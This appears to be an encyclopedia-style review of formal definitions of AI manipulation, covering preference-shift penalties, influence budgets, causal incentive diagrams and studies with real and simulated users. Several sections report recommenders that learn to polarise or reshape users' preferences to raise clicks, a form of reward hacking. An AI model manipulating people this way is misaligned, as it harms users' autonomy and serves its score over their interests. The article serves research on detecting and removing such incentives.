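# Formal definitions of AI manipulation: natural preference shifts, causal incentives and intent

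## What a definition of AI manipulation has to do

AI manipulation is undue influence by an AI system on a person. Influence here means any change, good or bad, that the system causes in someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. What makes influence undue is disputed. Since about 2018, a fairly small group of researchers has tried to answer that question mathematically, so that engineers could check a system for manipulation before releasing it, or train it not to manipulate. Most of the founding work is theory and small simulations.

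The usual example is a recommender system, the software that picks which posts, videos or articles a person sees on a news or social media site. Suppose a company trains one to collect clicks. The system can get more clicks by learning what each user likes and supplying it. It can also change what the user likes into something easier to supply, which nobody asked it to do. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes might produce more clicks than others. A platform may hold more content for one taste than for another, and people with strong preferences may click more than people with mild ones. A system that made mild preferences stronger would then get more clicks without getting any better at predicting what people want.

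Something like this may have happened on a large scale. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) described how YouTube's recommender, built to maximise viewing time, seemed to offer more and more extreme material. One researcher found that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Such anecdotes show what the system recommended, but they are little evidence of how anyone's tastes changed. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues wrote that no one had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

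### Policies, preferences and baselines

Much of the vocabulary in the formal work comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that score well. The score is called the reward, and might be a click or a minute of viewing. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far.

Whether a recommender learns to shift users' preferences depends a good deal on how many future steps its training takes into account. A short-horizon (or "myopic") recommender learns to pick whatever is most likely to get a click now. Long-horizon training adds up clicks across many steps, so a recommendation that fails today can still raise the total if it makes later ones succeed. Suppose a user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, and one irritating right-wing article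 would permanently raise the first figure to 42 per cent. Showing that article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 of a click on average, but each left-wing article afterwards gains 0.02. The provocation therefore increases total clicks if more than fifteen left-wing recommendations follow, though a short-horizon system should not learn to use it, because it makes an immediate click less likely.

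In these models, a preference is a score over options. Carroll and colleagues describe each item of content by a list of numbers, *x*, and the user at time *t* by a matching list, *u*ₜ. The item's value to the user is the two lists multiplied term by term and added up, *u*ₜ · *x*. A preference shift is a change in *u*ₜ over time. For example, suppose the lists have only two entries, politics and cookery, and a user starts at (0.2, 0.7). A purely political item, (1, 0), is worth 0.2 to this user. If a month of recommendations moves the user to (0.9, 0.1), the same item is worth 0.9, and the company's figures show an improvement. The figures don't show whether the recommendations got better or the user changed. A system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still perform well by the standard measures, as long as the person stayed engaged.

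Preferences are also hidden from the system, which records only behaviour. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but they will respond quite differently to an article on federal politics. Any definition that refers to preferences therefore needs a way to estimate them.

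People change anyway, so a change in a user is not enough to hold the system responsible. That requires a counterfactual comparison between what happened and a baseline, which is what would have happened if the system had behaved differently or been absent. If someone becomes absorbed in politics during an election year, the recommender's effect will look small against a baseline in which they followed the campaign in the newspapers, and large against one in which their interests stayed the same. Critics say the choice of baseline hides a value judgment.

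### Sorting manipulation from teaching

A definition of manipulation is of little use if it cannot separate manipulation from teaching, advice and persuasion, which also change people, usually on purpose. Philosophers have the same difficulty with human manipulators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, and divides the problem into two questions. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. Engineers tend to treat the two as one, because when they train a system to avoid a quantity, they have already decided to treat that quantity as bad.

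A definition of manipulation has to identify some feature of the influence beyond the fact that it occurred. Every recommender policy has some influence on preferences, so a definition that counted all influence as manipulation would apply to every policy equally. Influence can still be objectionable even when some influence is unavoidable. Defenders of "nudges" (small, non-coercive changes to how a choice appears) have argued roughly the opposite, on the grounds that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level and it may as well be the fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

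The definition also has to be computable. A judge can decide case by case, but a company choosing between two policies needs a number for each, preferably before deploying either to real users. If the number will also guide training, the company must be able to subtract it from the reward as a penalty.

These demands conflict. Measuring how far preferences moved is comparatively easy once they can be estimated, but it treats a good history course the same as propaganda. Asking whether the person changed for good reasons separates the two cases correctly, but the answer is much harder to quantify. Much of the disagreement between the formal approaches is about how to trade off these demands.

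### How the worry entered machine learning

The best-known version of this worry comes from the 2019 book *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argued that the way to maximise clicks is to change users so they are more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Quanta Magazine reported that Russell's suggested remedy was for machines to learn people's "meta-preferences", their views about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable.

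Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave a more technical treatment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by altering its users so that they are easier to predict, and measured accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Krueger and colleagues did not regard such shifts as bad in themselves. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make its own predictions false. Nor did they want to prevent preference changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They noted that removing a system's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep people as they are.

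Krueger and colleagues' main contribution was to separate three things that are easy to confuse. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the score, revealed if the learning algorithm can detect it, and pursued if the trained system acts on it. To see when an incentive becomes revealed, they built very simple tests. In one, the system has to guess two numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number stops the first from varying in the next round, so the system can accept a slightly worse score now to make the later task easier. Systems given ordinary training did not learn to do this. When the researchers added an outer layer of training, which periodically copied the best performers in a population of learners and discarded the worst, the systems often did, although the measure of success had not changed.

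In a toy simulation of news recommendation, the same outer layer led to accurate predictions sooner and to faster, larger drift in the simulated users' interests. The simulation was built to include drift, so it gives no estimate of what real news sites do. It does suggest that keeping a system short-sighted is hard, because selection among the learners reintroduced a long horizon even though each learner trained only for the present step.

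Evans and Kasirzadeh named the problem "user tampering" and formally defined it. They say others had theorised about it but nobody had formalised or demonstrated it. Let π be the policy that a recommender has learned, and let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The recommender exploits user tampering if the two policies differ in at least one situation *s*, so that π(*s*) ≠ π′(*s*). This counterfactual comparison is between policies rather than people. Researchers can compute it in a simulation, where they can switch off the effect of recommendations on preferences. However, the definition does poorly at separating manipulation from teaching. A recommender that learned to start readers on easy novels, because they would later come to enjoy difficult ones, would also be tampering.

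Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation had three news sources (left, centre and right) and five users, each represented by three click probabilities. The "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. They built in one rule, loosely based on social media research, that partisans who see articles from the opposing side gradually become more partisan. They then trained a recommender on runs of 30 recommendations using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

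With the partisan users, the learned policy first tested which side they were on, then showed them mostly articles from the other side, even though these got few clicks. This hardened the users' views, and the policy spent the second half of the run showing them what they now wanted. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it mostly recommended centrist articles. A crude alternative policy, which chose sources at random for the first third of the run and then stayed with whichever had done best, earned similar reward, but repeated training kept producing the polarising policy.

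That last finding is the most troubling because a company could not rely on a suspicious jump in clicks to reveal the strategy. Still, the result shows only that a learning algorithm will find such a strategy when one exists, in a simulated world with three sources and one psychological rule. The 2021 version of the paper concluded that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. The later conference version urges only "significant caution", which is about as much as the simulation can support.

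### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) surveys earlier partial proposals and sorts the possible notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each axis captures part of the concept, but none is clearly both necessary and sufficient.

A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so is a way to raise its score. Such an incentive is not sufficient for manipulation. A tutoring program rewarded for its pupils' marks has an incentive to change what they believe about fractions, but teaching them fractions is not manipulation. The tests of 2020 also showed that a system may have an incentive without acting on it. An incentive is not clearly necessary either, because even short-horizon recommenders, which are not supposed to gain anything from changing their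 users, can influence them in systematically undesirable ways.

In this literature, a system intends an effect if it chooses an action because of that effect, which doesn't imply that the system is conscious. Requiring intent rules out accidents, but the tutor also acts on purpose. And if a feed reliably made its readers more fearful as a by-product, many people would object just as strongly without needing to know what the system intended.

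Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. As a criterion for manipulation, it fits hidden advertising and misdirection well but fits nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure poorly, because these are commonly called manipulation yet are hard to miss, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Covert influence may also not always be manipulation. For example, philosophers of nudging disagree about whether it is manipulative to place fruit at eye level when a diner may never notice why it is there.

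The remaining criterion, harm, does not reliably identify manipulation, though it is perhaps what people care about most. Someone tricked into a healthier diet can end up better off and still reasonably complain of manipulation, while honest advice sometimes turns out badly. Judging harm also requires a standard of better and worse, and a system that has changed what a person values may also have changed that standard.

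An early version of *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* combined three of the axes and left out harm. Its abstract counted a system as manipulative if it acts as though it were deliberately and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person or another agent. This definition would include the well-meant trick, because it doesn't require harm, and exclude the open guilt trip, because it requires covertness. The version published in October 2023 dropped the proposal. It maps the possible definitions without choosing one, and explains why each axis is difficult to include.

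Four approaches to defining manipulation have developed. The first compares how users change with how they would have changed anyway, known as their natural preference shift, and treats large departures as suspect. The second uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what, to find and remove the system's incentive to change the user. The third is based on intent, meaning whether the system chose its action because of the effect on the person. The fourth, the main non-formal alternative, is based on whether the influence engaged, bypassed or undermined the person's reasoning.

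## Comparing users with how they would have changed anyway

Nobody can list every preference change that would be good for a person, and a list of bad changes would probably include some that teachers and friends cause. But designers may be able to name a few changes that they have no particular reason to worry about, which Carroll and colleagues call "safe shifts". They propose that before a company deploys a new recommender, it estimate how the system would change users, measure how far those changes depart from the safe shifts, and investigate if the departure is large.

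Much of the method's appeal is that designers can use it without a theory of manipulation or of the good life. Their list of safe shifts can also be incomplete, because leaving out a harmless shift only causes a false alarm. Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems reason similarly. Nobody can list everything a household robot shouldn't break, so they penalise the robot for leaving the house in a different state from some baseline.

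The usual alternative, training a recommender for engagement alone, is also hard to defend because it in effect sets the penalty for changing users at zero. The right penalty is uncertain, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it should not be zero, and they see their own as a way to hedge between several reasonable views of what it should be.

### From clicks to preferences

The method uses records of past interactions. At each step, the recommender shows the user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. As before, *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ is the value of the chosen item to the user at step *t*. The user's preferences are part of a larger internal state, which also includes, for example, what the user expects to find in the feed. Each slate may change this state by a rule the company doesn't know.

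To infer preferences from clicks, the designer must assume something about how people choose. Carroll and colleagues assume that the chance of picking an item is proportional to e^(β *u*ₜ · *x*), where β measures how consistently the person chooses. If a slate has two items, worth 0.7 and 0.2 to the user, the user picks the better one about 62 per cent of the time when β is 1 and about 88 per cent of the time when β is 4.

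A lot depends on this assumption because it settles in advance what a click reveals, which the identical records of Alice and Bob left open. Carroll and colleagues think an assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. The standard way to learn both a hidden state and its link to behaviour requires knowing how many dimensions the user's internal state has, and works only if that state changes linearly. They add that earlier work on preference shifts went further and assumed the whole rule by which preferences change.

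They then train a neural network on the records. The network takes a user's slates and clicks so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model converts this distribution into a prediction of the next click, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit users' actual clicks. The training data contain no preferences, so the network learns about them only by learning to predict clicks. In principle it could predict clicks accurately while inferring the wrong preferences, because different preferences can produce the same clicks.

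To forecast the effect of a new recommendation policy before anyone deploys it, the researchers use the network as a simulated user. The policy picks a slate, the simulated user clicks on an item, the program adds both to the history, and the network produces a new estimate of the preferences. Repeating this over many steps and users gives a forecast of how the population would change. The forecast may go wrong if the new policy leads to histories quite unlike any in the records. A platform that has tried many different policies should have less trouble with this.

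Existing users are harder to assess because the old recommender may already have changed their preferences. If it hardened someone's views last year, a forecast made today starts from the hardened views as if they were the person's own. Carroll and colleagues therefore train additional networks to estimate a user's initial preferences from later clicks, and then to predict how those preferences would have changed under a different policy. These estimates of what would have happened were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts, which is a problem because the training penalty relies on them.

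### Safe shifts and the distance from them

The simplest definition of a safe shift is no shift, so any departure from the user's initial preferences counts as potentially problematic. Carroll and colleagues call this standard "very crude", since people change their minds all the time and don't want a recommender that works to prevent it.

Their other candidate is the natural preference shift. Ideally, this would be how people's preferences would change if they were "omniscient" and had full control over the process, able to access and take in all the content rather than a short list picked for them. No such people exist, so the researchers approximate this shift with the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks slates at random. A random slate is still short and still affects what the user believes is available, but the recommender no longer steers the user. Critics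 dispute whether this is a good stand-in for having no recommender.

The method then needs a distance between the changes that a policy causes and the safe ones:

D = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(policy) − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(safe)]

Here E means the average over chance outcomes, and *x*ₜ is the item the user picks under the policy. The formula adds up the value of these items to the user and subtracts the value the same items would have had if the user had changed in the safe way. A large D means that the recommendations suit the user's preferences under this policy much better than the preferences the user would otherwise have had.

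Suppose a recommender shows only topic A for three steps, and the user's liking for A rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Under random slates, it would have risen only to 0.55.

| Step | Liking for A under the policy | Liking for A under random slates | Gap from random slates | Gap from initial liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
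| Total | 2.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The distance from the natural shift is 0.55, and the distance from the initial preferences is 0.6. They are close because this user would hardly have changed anyway. If random slates had also brought the user to 0.9 by the same steps, the first distance would be zero and the second would still be 0.6.

A company can also train against these distances by subtracting each from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Since each D already contains the engagement term, the result simplifies. What remains is (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) times engagement, plus ν₁ times the items' value by the initial preferences, plus ν₂ times their value by the natural ones. Dividing through by the first factor gives the form that Carroll and colleagues use:

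E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(policy) + ν₁′ *x*ₜ · *u*₀ + ν₂′ *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(random)]

The recommender is scored on how well its choices suit three versions of the user: the current one, the original one and the one that random slates would have produced. In the experiments all three count equally, which is the same as penalising each distance with a weight of one third. In the example, showing topic A scores 2.1 + 1.5 + 1.55 = 5.15. Showing topic B, which the user likes at a steady 0.6 whatever happens, would score 1.8 for each version, or 5.4 in total. Penalised training therefore favours B, whereas training for engagement alone favours A, by 2.1 to 1.8.

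D can be negative, so it is not a true distance. If the same recommender had bored the user, so that liking for A fell from 0.5 to 0.4 and then 0.3, D from the natural shift would be −0.35, and subtracting it would give the recommender a small bonus. This does little harm in training as long as the user's current liking still has a positive weight in the total. It matters more when a company uses D to check a system, because positive and negative gaps cancel. A recommender that increases liking for A in half its users and reduces it in the other half by the same amount could have an average D of zero.

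D also leaves out anything the user was not shown. Suppose three steps of topic A had also destroyed the user's interest in topic B, which random slates would have left intact. The user picked only items about A, so D would still be 0.55. This is a serious omission for a measure of manipulation, because people fear that recommenders narrow their interests. Carroll and colleagues do say that other distances could easily replace theirs.

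False alarms also do more harm when D is a training penalty than when it is only a warning. A recommender that got a bored teenager interested in chess would have a high D, because random slates would rarely have done the same. Someone reviewing a warning could look at the case and approve it, but a training penalty would apply without review and teach the recommender not to suggest chess.

### A simulation in which manipulation pays

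Testing the method requires knowing users' true preferences, which no real dataset contains, so Carroll and colleagues simulated the users. They represented preferences and content as directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user whose preference points the same way and −1 to a user whose preference points the opposite way. The users' preferences started clustered around 130°.

The rule for how these users change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, they tend towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, since those are more convenient to have. They expect future feeds to contain even more of whatever was most common in the last one, so a recommender can shift their preferences by filling the feed with one kind of content.

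The researchers then made users with certain tastes choose more consistently. Consistent users more often pick what they value, so they generate more engagement. Consistency peaks near 80° and 270°, and is highest near 270°, with a β of 4 against 1. Under random slates, most of the cohort drifts towards 80°. A recommender that maximises engagement over the whole run does better by shifting them to 270°, even though content from that region is worth about −0.77 to a user whose preferences still point to 130°. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will be like this.

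The dataset held 10,000 simulated histories, or trajectories, of 10 steps each, with 7,500 used for training and the other 2,500 for checking. On the held-out histories, the network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of change. It still worked when the choice model was somewhat wrong, although larger errors made its estimates worse. A worse choice model also predicted clicks less accurately, so a company would have some chance of noticing the problem.

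In half of the histories, the past recommender had shown random slates 80 per cent of the time, so the network was trained on plenty of behaviour close to the baseline. A network trained on data from a platform that has never shown anything like a random feed would have to extrapolate much further.

The main experiment trained four recommenders directly on the simulated users, one for each combination of penalty or no penalty and long or myopic horizon. The scores below are averages over 1,000 runs, and their sum is what the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise.

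| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. It earned the most engagement, but if users' preferences had developed under random slates instead, they would, on balance, have disliked what it showed. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same way, but less strongly.

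With the penalty, long-horizon training kept users much closer to both baselines. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, but few companies would consider a loss of that size slight. Compared with the unpenalised myopic recommender, the loss is about 8 per cent. Oddly, the penalised myopic recommender earned more engagement than the unpenalised one. The researchers call its behaviour "somewhat arbitrary", since it pursues the combined score one step at a time without planning where users will end up.

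The top score of 16.05 is little evidence that the sum is a good measure of manipulation. The penalised recommenders learned to maximise exactly this sum, so a high score shows that the training worked. Comparing the two unpenalised recommenders is more informative, because neither trained on the measure. The long-horizon one scored 35 per cent lower than the myopic one, and the researchers also judged it worse from plots of the users' preferences.

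But that view is the only independent standard in the experiment. Carroll and colleagues were worried that users ended up in one place, and asked how it would look if the circle were a political axis. Nothing in the simulation makes 270° worse for a user than 80°.

For the penalised long-horizon recommender, the distance D from the initial preferences is negative (5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93). These users would have enjoyed their recommendations more if their preferences had never changed, yet the formula counts this in the recommender's favour.

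### When the user model is also an estimate

A real company would have to train and evaluate its recommender on the learned model of users, because it would not have the true users to train on. Carroll and colleagues repeated the long-horizon experiment in this way, then scored the new recommenders against the true simulated users. The unpenalised recommender had a sum of 3.36 and the penalised one 15.52. The penalty therefore worked almost as well as before, even though training had relied entirely on estimated preferences.

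The model's estimates were less reliable. It scored the unpenalised recommender at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It also estimated the value of that recommender's choices, judged by natural preferences, at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. Its estimate of 15.15 for the penalised recommender was close to the truth. Carroll and colleagues stress that the model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. That may be enough for choosing between two such different systems, but the large errors made the unpenalised recommender look better than it was, and a company that approved any system scoring above 7 would have approved it.

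Carroll and colleagues acknowledge other ways their results might not carry over to real people. Their simulated users change in response to beliefs about the feed, whereas real users also change in response to beliefs about the world, and learning those dynamics could require far more data, and more varied data. The simulated users also have to pick something from every slate and cannot leave, although the researchers say that adding an empty option would fix this. A deeper limitation is that the model defines a "preference" as whatever explains a person's choice at that moment, so it would represent someone who watches gossip videos every night but wishes they didn't only as preferring gossip videos.

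### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the comparison with a baseline into a hard limit. They write θₜ for the person's preferences at step *t*, including both passing wants and lasting values. A designer chooses a baseline policy, and the gap Δₜ is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the actual policy and under the baseline. They call their rule "bounded influence", and it has two parts:

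Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

B is the budget for total influence over the period, and δ is the most influence the system may have at any one step. In the earlier example the gaps were 0, 0.2 and 0.35, which add up to 0.55. With a budget of 0.6 and a step limit of 0.3, the recommender would stay within the budget but break the step limit at the third step. If the limit were a penalty instead of a constraint, enough engagement would make up for this. Under the constraint, the policy is unacceptable however much engagement it produces.

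The rule fixes two of the faults in D. It compares preferences directly, rather than the value of the chosen items, so a user's loss of interest in topic B would count even if the system never showed topic B. With an ordinary measure of distance, such as the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, the gap also cannot be negative. The baseline can vary with the setting. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some systems, but for educational software they suggest a comparison with a human tutor, so that ordinary teaching would no longer count as suspect.

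But the formulas have their own problems. δ limits the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. With δ at 0.3, the rule allows a sudden jump of 0.29 at the first step, but a drift of 0.01 per step eventually breaks it. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step, so someone who acquired a taste for opera and kept it would eventually use up any fixed B. Because Δₜ compares expected preferences, opposite changes can cancel. A policy with an even chance of pushing a person far to the left or equally far to the right might leave the expected position unchanged, making the gap zero.

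Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and report no experiment. They leave others to choose the baseline, the distance, B and δ, and say these choices are partly moral. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when the person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction. Bounded influence is one of their five proposed constraints. Another requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Limiting the size of a change cannot ensure this.

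### Evidence from real people

No published study appears to have tested Carroll and colleagues' penalty on real users or on language models. One likely reason is that experiments on a live platform can be costly and may reduce its revenue. Zhu, Qin and colleagues gave this reason in *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022) for using simulated users, though they fitted some of those users to real click records. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) used real data from Amazon's book recommender, but its measure, "Barrier-to-Exit", concerns how hard it is for users to change their preferences and involves no comparison with a baseline.

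Zhu and colleagues measured change from the user's initial preferences. They ranked all the items by how likely the user would be to click on each one if it appeared alone, both before and after a series of recommendations, and compared the tops of the two lists. The result ranges from 0, when the top items are the same, to 1, when they are all different. Unlike D, it is never negative and includes items the user never saw.

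In the experiment based on records from an online game company, a recommender trained to maximise clicks produced a shift of 0.77 from users' starting preferences. A comparison policy that always ranked items by those initial preferences still produced a shift of 0.65, so most of the change also occurred without a recommender trained to maximise clicks. This is a good reason to prefer a baseline that allows for ordinary change. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be manipulated, but they tested models of real users, and they measured the shifts without training a system to avoid them.

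In experiments with chatbots, a control group can supply the baseline, and researchers don't have to infer preferences from clicks. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared people who talked aloud with a language model against a control group. Two versions of the model argued for opposing positions and moved opinions by −0.96 and +0.38. A third version, which was not told to take a side, still moved them by −0.37, so people who talk to such a model are a poor substitute for a control group.

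In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the control group read fixed statements instead of talking to a chatbot. The chatbot users' opinions changed by 0.12 points more than the control group's, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true difference could be zero or several times larger.

*DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of 4,088 Americans, is the closest thing to a test of safe shifts on real people. Its reference is the deliberative poll, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue with balanced information and then give their opinions again. Many people would trust the resulting changes of mind more than those produced by random content. Conversations with language models, which lasted ten minutes on average, shifted beliefs in a similar way to the polls. A control group that discussed an unrelated topic with a model showed no such association. This supports the idea of judging an AI system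 against a trusted process, although the experiment did not train any model to stay close to one. The association also does not show that the shifts were similar in size, since a model that moved people in the same directions as a deliberative poll, but twice as far on every question, would still have a perfect association with it.

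## Removing the system's incentive to influence the user

Carroll and colleagues penalize a recommender for changing its users' preferences, but the penalty does not fully remove the incentive to do so. A third of their combined score depends on how well the recommendations suit the user's current preferences, so the recommender can still raise its score by changing those preferences whenever the gain exceeds the penalty.

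Another approach is to make a system's score independent of what happens to a user's opinions. Training then gives the system no reason to change them, and nobody has to decide which opinions are good. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call writing down which preferences are desirable an "unenviable task". They prefer removing the incentive to change people to rewarding a system for steering them towards the right preferences. Much of this work comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members use causal models to study the incentives of AI systems.

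Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2023 post *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that penalties for change might also discourage new interests. A system penalised for departures from a baseline gains by keeping the user close to it. They write that systems under such penalties "try not to influence" the user, while the causal method produces systems that "don't try to influence" the user.

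### The recommender as a diagram

These researchers draw a causal influence diagram to find out which things a system benefits from changing. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for what its training maximises (its utility), and circles for everything else. An arrow means one thing directly affects another. An arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it decides.

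Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw the diagram for a recommender that maximises clicks. The user's original opinions affect the system's model of those opinions, which informs its decision about which posts to show. The posts then affect the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and these influenced opinions. Arrows may not form a loop, so the opinions appear twice, once before the posts and once after. The part that matters here is short:

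posts → influenced opinions → clicks

Posts also have an arrow straight to clicks, because people click on things they already like.

The diagram contains no numbers. To calculate anything, a researcher must add a rule for how each node depends on the nodes that point to it, and probabilities for whatever the diagram leaves out. Suppose a recommender can fill a user's feed with either politics or cookery. The user always clicks on half the cookery posts. With their original opinions, the user would click on 40 per cent of the political posts, but a feed full of politics hardens those opinions, which raises this to 60 per cent. The recommender therefore gets the most clicks by showing politics, at 0.6 clicks per post.

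The political posts would get 0.4 clicks from a user whose opinions had developed as they would with the cookery feed, so the other 0.2 of that 0.6 depends on having changed the user. The user in this comparison is hypothetical, since they see the political feed but have the opinions that go with the cookery feed. The model still contains enough information to calculate the 0.4.

Everitt and colleagues use this comparison to define an instrumental control incentive. Let *a* be the action that an optimal policy chooses, *a*′ some alternative, and *X*(*a*) the value that a variable *X* takes after action *a*. The system has an instrumental control incentive over *X* if, for every optimal policy, there is an alternative for which

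E[*U*(*a*, *X*(*a*′))] ≠ E[*U*(*a*, *X*(*a*))]

*U* is the total score, and the averages take account of what the system has observed. The right side is the score the system actually expects. The left side is the score it would expect if it took the same action but *X* behaved as though the system had taken the other action. In the example these scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. "Instrumental" means that changing the opinions is a way to get clicks, and the system gets no reward for the opinions themselves.

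The definition counts only what the system can affect. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but it usually has no move that brings this about. An older measure, the value of control, would count the resignation anyway. It would also count the user's original opinions, because the recommender might benefit if they were different, even though it cannot change them. The definition also excludes side effects. If every optimal policy made users gloomier, but their mood had no effect on clicks, the system would have no incentive to influence their mood.

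Everitt and colleagues proved that a designer can check for such an incentive by looking at the diagram. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over *X* if and only if one can follow the arrows from the decision to *X* and then on to the utility. In the recommender's diagram, influenced opinions and clicks lie on such a path, but the original opinions don't, because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

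The first half of the proof shows that the incentive requires a path from the decision to *X* and a path from *X* to the utility. Without the first path, the decision can't change *X*, and without the second, changing *X* doesn't affect the score. The second half shows that when both paths exist, at least one set of rules produces the incentive, such as one where each node along the paths copies the one before it.

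A path in the diagram shows that some set of numbers would create an incentive, but the real numbers might not. For example, if hardened users clicked on political posts no more than anyone else, the path would still be there but the incentive would be gone. If the diagram is right and has no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and that it is poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. They add that designers often know the relevant relationships because they chose the objective. That is true of the arrows into the reward, but designers don't often know how a person's mood, habits and opinions affect one another.

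### Rewarding predicted clicks

The path from posts through opinions to clicks has two arrows, and cutting either would remove the incentive. A company can hardly stop posts from affecting opinions, but it can choose what to reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model of the user's original preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The user's actual opinions may still change, but they no longer affect the reward.

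In the example, the frozen model predicts 0.4 clicks for politics and 0.5 for cookery, so the recommender now chooses cookery. It still has an incentive to show posts the user likes, because the path from posts to predicted clicks remains.

The prediction must not include the effect of changing the user. A model trained on ordinary records would learn that political posts get 60 per cent of clicks, because those records include users whose opinions the posts had already changed. Rewarding the system for the clicks this model predicts would restore the incentive to influence users. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) suggest learning from users who have each seen only one post, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier version of the same research. This would work for a new service, but the original opinions of a user with ten years of history may be impossible to recover.

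Carroll and colleagues' term for a user's initial preferences resembles this approach, but a recommender trained on that term alone could still gain by changing the user. The term scores the item the user picks from a slate, and that pick depends on their current preferences. The recommender could therefore score higher if changing the user led them to pick items their former self would have valued more. A frozen model removes this incentive only if it also predicts which item the original user would have picked.

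Carey and colleagues warn that removing the incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose a company froze its model of users' political opinions but let the reward depend on their current mood. If angry users click more, and the posts that make them angry also harden their views, the recommender would learn to show almost the same posts as before, even though the diagram would correctly show no incentive over opinions.

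### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues turned the frozen model into a general method. They divide the world into a robust part, which the system may use as it likes, and a delicate part, which it should not use as a means to an end. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for ("subtle") and easy to harm on purpose ("manipulable"). Their example is a person's political beliefs.

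A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its values may have no acceptable ranking, or they may have one that nobody trusts the designers to write down. The law may forbid rewarding it, as with a share-trading system that could profit by moving the market price. Sometimes the reward can't be enforced, because the state is the machinery that computes the reward and a system that altered it would escape punishment. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

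A system can still have an incentive to influence a delicate state that its reward leaves out, if that state affects something the reward includes. Suppose a news site rewards its recommender only for subscription renewals. If angrier readers renew more often, there is a causal path from articles through political opinions to renewals, so the recommender has an incentive to influence those opinions.

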